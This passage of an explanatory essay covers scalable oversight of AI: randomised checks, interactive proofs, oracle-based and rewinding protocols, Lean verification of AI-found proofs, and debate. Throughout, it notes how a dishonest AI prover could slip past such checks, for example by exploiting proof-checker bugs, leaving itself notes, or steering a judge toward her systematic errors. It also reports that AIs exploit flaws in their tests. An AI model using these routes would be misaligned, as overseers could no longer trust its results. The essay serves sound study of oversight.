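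Each time she repeats the test with new coin flips, her chance of missing the mistake halves, so after 20 rounds it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For the large matrices, each round takes about three million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about 60 million instead of a billion. She doesn't need to know how the AI worked out its answer, but if that answer is wrong, she won't learn the correct product from the test.

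This is a much stronger guarantee than Cotra's untrained medical overseers had. The probability depends only on the overseer's coin tosses, so it holds whether the prover is careless or malicious. However, the prover must hand over C before the overseer tosses the coins. An AI that knew her vector would be (1, 0) could report the wrong matrix in the example without being caught.

### Questioning a prover

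An overseer can also ask questions instead of only reading a fixed certificate. In an interactive proof, which theorists introduced in 1985, an overseer with limited computing power exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited power and uses randomness to choose its questions. The proof must still be complete and sound.

Asking the prover questions helps a great deal. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that the problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). "Reasonable" again means a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE includes the question of whether a set of wedding rules is impossible to satisfy, so a prover can convince the couple that no guest list works, even though nobody knows how to give them a short certificate.

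The method turns the rules into algebra. Take two rules, "invite Ann" and "invite Bob". Let x be 1 if Ann is invited and 0 if she isn't, and define y the same way for Bob. The product xy is 1 if a list obeys both rules and 0 if it doesn't, so adding xy over all four possible lists gives the number of lists that work, which is 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 0.

1. The overseer asks the prover to add up over Bob only and leave x in the formula. The correct result is x times 0 plus x times 1, which is x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends a false formula instead, such as the constant 0.
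2. The overseer picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, say 7, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 0, but the correct value is 7. The prover now has to defend the claim that 7y, added up over Bob's two options, comes to 0.
3. The prover sends another false formula, again the constant 0, and the overseer picks a random number for y, say 4. Nothing remains to be added up, so she multiplies 7 by 4 herself. She gets 28, which is not 0, and rejects the claim.

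Two different formulas of this simple kind can give the same value for at most one number, so the prover had at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection each time she picked a number. With 100 guests, the formulas are longer and she needs a wider range of numbers, but she needs only 100 rounds instead of checking 10^30 guest lists.

The prover may still have to compute a sum over all those lists, which no AI could do. Researchers who want to use these proofs in practice therefore look for "doubly-efficient" ones, in which an honest prover can finish in a reasonable time and the overseer needs far less.

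### A checker who makes mistakes

These theorems assume that overseers never misread a number or lose their place. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for an overseer who makes such mistakes. She keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor each time a check passes. She accepts the claim when the score reaches a threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of time.

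The multiplier depends on two probabilities. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, which is 1/2 for Freivalds' test. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check she carries out incorrectly, so it passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each pass multiplies her score by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)).

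To keep the false acceptance rate at or below 5 per cent, the overseer accepts a claim only if her score reaches 20. The score starts at 1. If the claim is false, each check either reduces the score to zero or raises it, but on average the score doesn't grow, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds however the AI adapts its answers to her questions.

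If she never made mistakes, five rounds of Freivalds' test would take her score to 32. If she carries out only 90 per cent of the rounds correctly, five take it to 19.9, so she needs a sixth. Her mistakes can also make her reject a correct product, so each round she adds to guard against false claims gives a true one another chance to fail. In the worst case, a correct product survives all six rounds only 53 per cent of the time. If she gets 99 per cent of the rounds right, five are enough again, and a correct product survives them at least 95 per cent of the time.

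Breaking a job into small checks can still be worthwhile. In one example, a person checks the product of two 20-by-20 matrices either by multiplying them directly or by running Freivalds' test five times, with the same total effort. Direct multiplication is an exact method, but the researchers assume that she would make a mistake about 6 per cent of the time, which is too often for a 5 per cent limit on false acceptance. The five tests together accept a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 91 per cent of the time. The researchers chose these error rates themselves and tested no people. Direct multiplication also meets the targets if its assumed mental load is halved.

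In one set of experiments, a weaker AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then accepted or rejected its answers. On 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted, without any revision, 67 per cent of Sonnet's right initial answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on purpose, Haiku accepted between 6 and 9 per cent of them. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of right answers and 32 per cent of wrong ones, so its approval there was no evidence that an answer was right, and perhaps slight evidence that it was wrong.

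Haiku could ask any question, and nobody knew how likely its questions were to catch an error. Zhang and colleagues would not count such questions towards a score, because passing a check is evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it. They suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers and may have challenged only the parts it partly understood.

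### One fault in twenty

Random checks are an easy way to get a known chance of catching an error. Zhang and colleagues imagine an AI that draws up a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement for that to be true, such as Lee's two sessions not overlapping, and checks requirements at random against the records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check on Lee's sessions will fail whatever the AI tells her.

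Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one. If she checks one requirement at random, she has a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem. If she draws from the full list each time, she needs 59 checks to bring that chance below 5 per cent, since 0.95 to the power of 58 is still slightly above 0.05. Checking all 20 in order would take about a third as many checks. Even if she never repeats a requirement, she still has a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem after 19 checks, so she has to check all 20 to get below 5 per cent.

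Random checking becomes harder as the list of requirements grows. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a conference with only ten sessions can have 100 requirements. An organiser who carries out 90 per cent of her checks correctly would need 332 passes in a row, and she would almost certainly get some of them wrong. Random checks are therefore a poor way to look for a single fault, however clever the prover is.

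Random checks work very well if a false claim always leaves many faults. Suppose any false claim corrupts at least 10 per cent of the steps that support it. Each check then misses with a probability of at most 0.9, so 29 checks bring the chance of missing every fault below 5 per cent, whether the argument has 100 steps or a hundred million. Much of the theory of efficient checking is about ensuring that a false claim causes many detectable faults. In Freivalds' test, one wrong entry among a million shows up for at least half of the random vectors.

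### Human judgement as an oracle

Whether an output is correct depends, for many of the outputs an overseer needs to check, on what people think of it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider an AI that writes long legal contracts, where a passage is correct if a competent person would judge it so. Nobody can write out that judgement as a formula, so the only way to get a verdict is to show the person the passage. Theorists call such a source of answers an oracle, meaning that people can ask it questions but can't inspect how it works. They treat a large database, such as the web, in the same way.

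IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle. In the example with Ann and Bob, the overseer's last step was to set x to 7 and y to 4 and work out the formula's value. She could do this because she had the formula, even though no guest can receive seven invitations. A lawyer acting as the oracle can only tell her whether a clause is fair, which amounts to a 1 or a 0. The lawyer has no answer for a clause with a value of 7, so the overseer can't take the last step.

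A proof method "relativizes" if it works with any oracle. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, who believe that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Debate between two AIs relativizes, but it relies on one of them being truthful. Chen and colleagues wanted a method that works with a single AI that may be lying.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such method can work efficiently for every computation. Suppose a result depends on a million unpredictable verdicts, and changing any one of them would change the result. A dishonest AI needs to falsify only one, and the overseer can't be confident of finding the false one without asking for nearly all of them.

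Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If changing up to 10 per cent of the answers can't affect the result, an AI that reports a wrong result must have falsified more than 10 per cent of them. Their simplest method works like this:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and writes down every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the overseer a short fingerprint of this record, which stops it from changing the record later without detection.
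2. Using a standard cryptographic method, the AI proves that it has a record with this fingerprint and that the answers in it lead to the result it reports.
3. The overseer picks entries at random, and the AI reveals them. She puts the same questions to the oracle herself and rejects the result if any answer differs.

She needs about 1/ε questions, where ε is the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the result. The researchers use 2/ε, which is 20 questions when ε is 10 per cent. The chance of missing every false answer is then at most 12 per cent. As before, 29 questions bring it below 5 per cent. A long contract needs no more questions than a short one if ε stays the same.

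Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one person's verdict doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority view. This corrects occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make every important claim robust. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and five lawyers judge whether each one is harmless. To hide a single ruinous clause, the AI has to falsify only three of the 5,000 verdicts. The overseer would then need almost 5,000 random checks to keep her chance of missing all three below 5 per cent. A client would usually want to know whether every clause is harmless, and that claim isn't robust, even though the claim that most clauses are harmless is.

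The lawyers could also all be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct, so they can show the overseer only that an AI has faithfully reported what people would say. If most doctors share a misconception, asking five of them won't reveal it, and a sound proof will certify it as correct.

Chen and colleagues also have a method that needs only one question and no robustness, but it works only if a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle. Such an oracle does have answers at values like 7. They show how to turn a database into such an oracle, but nobody has done this for a lawyer's sense of what is fair.

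### Rewinding the prover

An overseer can save a copy of an AI's state, ask a question, restore the copy and ask something else, which she can't do with a human witness. The AI doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its new answer to fit. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in place of the fingerprint. The overseer returns to the same saved state for every question, so the AI's answers are effectively fixed in advance.

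This makes the method faster and means it no longer relies on cryptography, which depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. The overseer still needs to ask the oracle only about 1/ε questions. But rewinding works only if it erases everything. If the AI can leave itself notes in a file or on a website, it can learn what she has already asked, and the guarantee fails. An overseer would therefore have to block many of the tools that make AI agents useful.

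Guan and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier, used in place of a person, that receives only six pixels at a time and identifies the digit correctly 59 per cent of the time. The computation gave it many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether it chose a particular digit for most of them. The researchers increased the number of views from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million. The overseer, here a computer program, queried the oracle a median of about 76 times across this range, and 80 times at the largest size. Even so, its chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion.

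The number of questions hardly changed because the majority was about equally robust at every size. A dishonest prover would have had to falsify about 30 per cent of the votes to reverse the majority in a typical image. An overseer who checks 78 votes at random would miss that much fraud less than once in a trillion attempts.

However, the overseer didn't need the prover because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, it could have estimated the majority itself by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when a computation combines the oracle's answers in a more complicated way, or uses some of them to decide what to ask next, and their test did neither. They also picked 50 images with a fairly clear majority. The experiment is good evidence that the method can run with reasonable resources, but it doesn't show how many of the judgements people care about are robust.

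### What the overseer has to know beforehand

All of these methods start from a claim that is definitely true or false, so Zhang and colleagues leave out preferences, creative work and contested judgements. An overseer could use the methods to check that a schedule has no conflicts, but not that it is a good schedule, unless someone first decides what a good schedule would be. Oracles don't remove this requirement, because someone still has to decide which questions to put to people and how to combine their answers into a verdict.

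Someone also has to specify the check and show how likely it is to catch a false claim. The organiser's random draws give a known chance of exposing a conflict only because her list of requirements is complete. If she forgets that one speaker uses a wheelchair, the schedule can pass every check and still put him in a room he can't reach. If the records have the wrong times, the schedule can match them and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues take the chance of catching a false claim as given and don't show how to work it out for an ordinary conversation with an AI.

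The slave boy could check his answer because Socrates had told him that the square's area should be eight. An official checking an AI's plan for public services has no such number until someone decides how long a wait is acceptable.

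## What do machine-checked proofs show about results no human found?

Mathematicians can usually say exactly what would count as a proof before anyone has one. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures that people had worked on for decades, and mathematicians confirmed some of the proofs before anyone understood them. Those proofs are the clearest counterexamples to the dilemma's claim that an overseer who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether it is right.

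### A program that checks every step

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. Leonardo de Moura created the proof assistant Lean in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular such language among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written and checked in Lean.

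Suppose someone uses Lean, a proof assistant, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines an even number as twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b). Lean expands her proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems already proved, or from a few axioms. The step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b) uses the distributive law, which is proved in Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. If she had written "clearly" instead of giving a proof, Lean would have rejected it because the kernel would have had no steps to check.

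Machine checking is useful with AI because language models are good at writing "clearly" where a proof needs an argument. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, complained that the models cover gaps in long proofs with plausible-sounding filler. A tired referee might accept the filler, but Lean's kernel will reject it however well it is written.

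A reader therefore has to trust the kernel and the axioms rather than the author, and to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. If all three are in order, no false theorem can pass, so the check is sound without relying on randomness. Completeness used to be the laborious part, since somebody had to write out every step of a correct proof before Lean would accept it, but AI can now do much of that writing.

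### A counterexample anyone can check

Some results can be checked without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

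In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's Fable model. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, nearly every term has a factor of zero. For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate of its image is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

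The overseer must still check that the determinant is never zero. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes that a brief calculation gives −2 everywhere. To avoid the algebra, she could instead evaluate the determinant at random points, as in the interactive proofs above. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it were not always −2, and she chose x, y and z at random from 1,800 whole numbers, she would get −2 at most 1 per cent of the time.

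Finding the map was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients have to cancel, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao says it looks like a "massive miracle" and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. A patient student can nevertheless confirm it in an afternoon. She can verify the answer even though she didn't have it beforehand, and she benefits from being given it.

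### Seventeen million lines

Like Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis can't be proved by checking individual cases, because there are infinitely many. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, equals zero. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Nobody had read 17 million lines overnight. They checked four things instead:

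1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people tried this and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
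4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal version of the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before there was a proof, so, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his argument. The overseers had committed to the question before the prover answered it, much as the prover in Freivalds' test has to commit to an answer before the overseer tosses her coins.

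In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded his checks as he ran them. He reports that the proof has 175,187 modules and takes up about 62 gigabytes when exported. One independent checker finished checking it in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Two older versions gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. This kind of failure is harmless because it only delays the acceptance of a true theorem and doesn't let a false one through.

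Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an AI from the company behind the proof also helped to test it. This would be worrying if everyone had to take his word for the results, but he published the files and instructions, so anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the fastest check in under four minutes.

Most mathematicians already thought the Riemann hypothesis was true, so a sceptic might say that the overseers already had the answer and perhaps only recognised what they expected to see. The next case is harder to explain that way.

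### An algorithm nobody could test

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about problems like the wedding list, where each rule mentions at most three guests. Trying every list for n guests takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods can reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that it could never fall below some fixed fraction. Many researchers then assumed this to show that other problems were hard.

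In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI's model found an algorithm and proved in Lean that the exponent in its running time grows no faster than a constant times n(log log n)²/√(log n). *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the accompanying manuscript gives a slightly better bound that the Lean code doesn't cover. Either bound refutes ETH, because the factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

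It shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, it is still about 4.4 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, which makes the bound worse than trying every list. It falls to 0.4 when n is 2 to the power of a million. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Anthropic's algorithm needs more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables to beat brute force, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

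An overseer could therefore learn nothing about the claim by running the algorithm, because on any problem that fits in a computer's memory, it would behave exactly like the exhaustive search it was supposed to improve on. She would have to rely on the proof, which contradicts what researchers in her field had assumed for 27 years. If she could recognise only answers she already had, she would have rejected the proof.

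Impagliazzo said the first version of the proof that OpenAI sent him was completely unreadable, as 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* for the newspaper China Science Daily. OpenAI had asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and check the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. They were not paid and signed no confidentiality agreement. The team produced a more readable version before the announcement and planned a working group to write one that people could follow completely. It planned an online review meeting by the end of the year and another in person in 2027.

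Szeider also checked whether the Lean statement expresses the intended result, which a kernel can't do, and found that the statement does express it for the weaker bound.

### What a person still has to check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error. Buzzard writes in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the 722 came with some Lean code, and that the withdrawn papers did not. This is weak evidence for Lean, because more than half of the papers had no code, so a single error was more likely than not to occur among them even if Lean made no difference.

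Some of the code also proves less than a reader might assume. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. OpenAI's December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture have a similar gap. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the manuscripts claim that there are infinitely many. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but someone who needs the broader claim can't rely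 on that Lean proof.

A statement that looks right may be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. But suppose someone tries to fix it by requiring a to be greater than 0 and types "less than" by accident. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem now applies to nothing and is trivially true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

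Anyone who knows Lean could spot that slip in a single line, but the definitions behind a statement can be much longer. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. An AI wrote the library that contains the definitions, and about 5,600 lines of it are crucial to what the theorem means. Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

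He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a finite simple group, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. This is a good argument against that kind of mistake, but it doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite simple group, the list would be complete and the proof would be easy.

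The axioms also need checking, because Lean accepts an axiom without proof. The online repository *Riemann Hypothesis Formalization* offers a "conditional proof" whose axioms include a claim about the energy of the vacuum. Even if every step is valid, the conclusion depends on that claim. In Alpöge's case, Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and the third treats equivalent objects as the same.

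The remaining risk is a flaw in the checker. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and Buzzard reports the worry that AIs, which are known to exploit flaws in their tests, might find another. A person looking for an honest proof is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but rewarding a model for getting past the checker encourages a search for one. Using several independently written checkers helps, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. An overseer still has to trust set theory, as almost everyone else in mathematics does.

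Few people can do all of this alone. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An official who knows no mathematics would have to trust Buzzard, the people who vetted the definitions and the people who wrote the checkers. But the questions she would trust them on are fairly narrow, and others can repeat most of their work.

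### True, but why?

Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, was pleased with the counterexample but not quite satisfied. He told Roytburg that anyone can confirm it is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Buzzard told her that understanding something means making it fit in your brain, so that you could work it out again from the idea behind it. Someone who has only checked that three points land in the same place can't do that, and wouldn't know how to build a second counterexample.

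The October manuscripts were harder to understand. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, told him that the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

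Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, said that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, which quotes him, calls such results "verified but rootless", arguing that they lack roots in the tacit knowledge mathematicians use to teach, extend and judge a result. A proof checker examines the finished argument but doesn't assess which of its ideas are worth keeping. The paper also reports Tao's complaint that AI solutions often come from people who can't answer questions about them or give talks. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and fewer newcomers enter the field.

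Many of these proofs could fairly be called "rootless" when they appeared, but there is less reason to think they will stay that way. Mathematicians had a geometric explanation of the Jacobian counterexample within days, and Tao wrote his own version to reduce the number of apparent miracles. Less than four weeks after the ETH announcement, the blogger Siggy (2026) outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Human mathematicians also tend to publish polished proofs that hide how they found them, but readers can usually ask them how they did it.

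The larger difficulty may be how much there is to explain. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports the company's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Specialists may need months to understand one. For them, checking a result is now harder than finding it, the reverse of the usual situation, but the kernel can still check it with little effort. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI's help but warn that rushing to put everything into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

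How much this matters to an overseer depends on why she wanted the answer. If she only needs to know whether ETH is true, the machine-checked refutation is enough. By Socrates' standard, though, she doesn't have knowledge until she can explain why ETH is false, even if her belief has far better support than the slave boy's. She would need that explanation to decide which problem to work on next, or to notice that the formal statement didn't capture the point of the original question.

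### Which other outputs have a checker?

The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that proof assistants can also establish that hardware, software and network protocols meet their specifications, once someone has described both the system and the specification in mathematical terms. An overseer could ask an AI for a program along with a proof that the program does what she asked, and let the kernel check the proof.

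She has to be careful about what she asks for. Suppose she wants a program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI could easily prove that it does. She also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Leaving out that requirement is the same kind of mistake as the bad version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but fewer people will have looked at her specification than at Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

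Where there is no such checker, even a small false acceptance rate can do a lot of damage. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI that proposes results, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. It treats formal proof as a case where the check is nearly perfect. With a less reliable check, the share of wrong results among those kept rises as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose the check passes every correct result and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 proposals are new and correct and the rest are wrong, the AI keeps 1,000 good results and 90 bad ones. If only 50 are new and correct, it keeps 50 good results and about 100 bad ones, so most of what the overseer approves is false even though she is as careful as before.

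A kernel can't check most of what people ask of an AI. A chemist can't prove in Lean that a drug is safe, because its safety depends on patients' bodies as well as on definitions. A lawyer's sense of what is fair has no formal statement for a kernel to check. An overseer who wanted a proof that an AI never deceives its users would first have to define deception formally. If her definition left out some way of misleading people, the kernel could accept the proof even though the AI misled people in that way.

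## Can a judge who could not find the answer decide a debate between two AIs?

An official can't use a proof checker to find out whether a contract is fair, but she could ask a second AI to look for faults in the first one's answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making this a contest in which two equally capable AIs argue in front of a human judge, the overseer, whose verdict decides which AI gets a reward. They hoped this would let people supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves.

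### How a debate works

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both AIs see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which AI told her the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains whatever the loser loses.

Developers would train a model by having it debate a copy of itself many times. Afterwards it could answer questions directly, without a debate.

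Irving and colleagues imagine a person who asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska. The other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller may feel sure after each statement, then change her mind after the next. So the debate should continue, even if she feels ready to decide, until one AI has nothing left to say that would change her mind. By then the AIs are arguing about how long a passport takes, which she can look up.

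Debate avoids Meno's question because the judge only has to settle the last point on which the AIs disagree. She doesn't have to recognise the best destination in the world when she hears it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two champions play on from it to the end of the game, she can count the score.

Whether the judge can decide correctly depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a model that lies will keep losing to copies of itself that expose the lies, and training will teach it to be honest. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in any particular setting.

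### A million steps and one check

Suppose a bank account has a million entries. They are deposits, withdrawals, and fees that depend on the balance at the time, so finding the final balance means going through them in order. Alice says the account ends with £3,200, and Bob says this is wrong. The judge can check any single entry, but not all of them.

She asks Alice for the balance after 500,000 entries. If Bob accepts it, the mistake must be in the second half, and if he rejects it, the mistake must be in the first. Alice then gives the balance in the middle of the disputed half, and Bob again accepts or rejects it. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds only one of the million entries is left. Suppose it is a withdrawal of £40 from a balance of £2,461, and Alice says that this leaves £2,431. The judge does the subtraction, gets £2,421, and awards the debate to Bob.

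If Bob knows the correct balances, this always works. Alice's opening balance is right and the final one is wrong, so wherever they cut the stretch, one part begins with a right balance and ends with a wrong one. Bob picks that part every time. If Alice has told the truth throughout, Bob ends up disputing a correct subtraction.

The judge never works out the final balance. If she had checked entries at random, she would have needed to check 950,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding the one mistake. In the debate she checks only one entry, because Bob knows where the mistake is and gains by leading her to it.

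Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers and for simulating a physical system. The procedure also resembles a good code review. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another says that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace their disagreement to a single step, then to a library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the program.

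### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs reach, with a judge who needs only a reasonable number of steps. Alone, the judge can settle only problems she can solve quickly, which corresponds to P. With one AI, she can also settle problems for which the AI can give her a certificate to check, which corresponds to NP. With a second AI, she can test whether the first one's answer can withstand every objection, and further rounds let her test the objections in the same way.

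A debate ends with an ordinary question, unlike an interactive proof with a single prover, so it can also work when the answer is a lawyer's opinion about a clause.

The theorem assumes that both AIs play optimally, however much computing this takes. In the bank example, Bob has to know the correct balance at every point where Alice could be asked for one. No real AI could play optimally on every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy.

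It also assumes that the judge is reliable about small points. This is a demanding assumption, because a dishonest AI can influence which small point the debate ends on. Suppose the judge gets 99 per cent of entries right but always subtracts refunds when she should add them. If Alice's only false step is at a refund, the judge will side with Alice every time, not once in a hundred. The judge's false acceptance rate in a debate therefore depends more on the errors she makes consistently than on her average accuracy. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe.

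Finally, one of the AIs has to argue for the truth. The rewards are meant to ensure this, since Bob can't win by agreeing with Alice's lie. But two copies of one model may share a mistake, and then neither will dispute it. Guan and colleagues object that people most need oversight when they don't know whether they can trust any AI. Their method therefore uses a single prover and doesn't assume it is truthful.

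### When nobody can find the mistake

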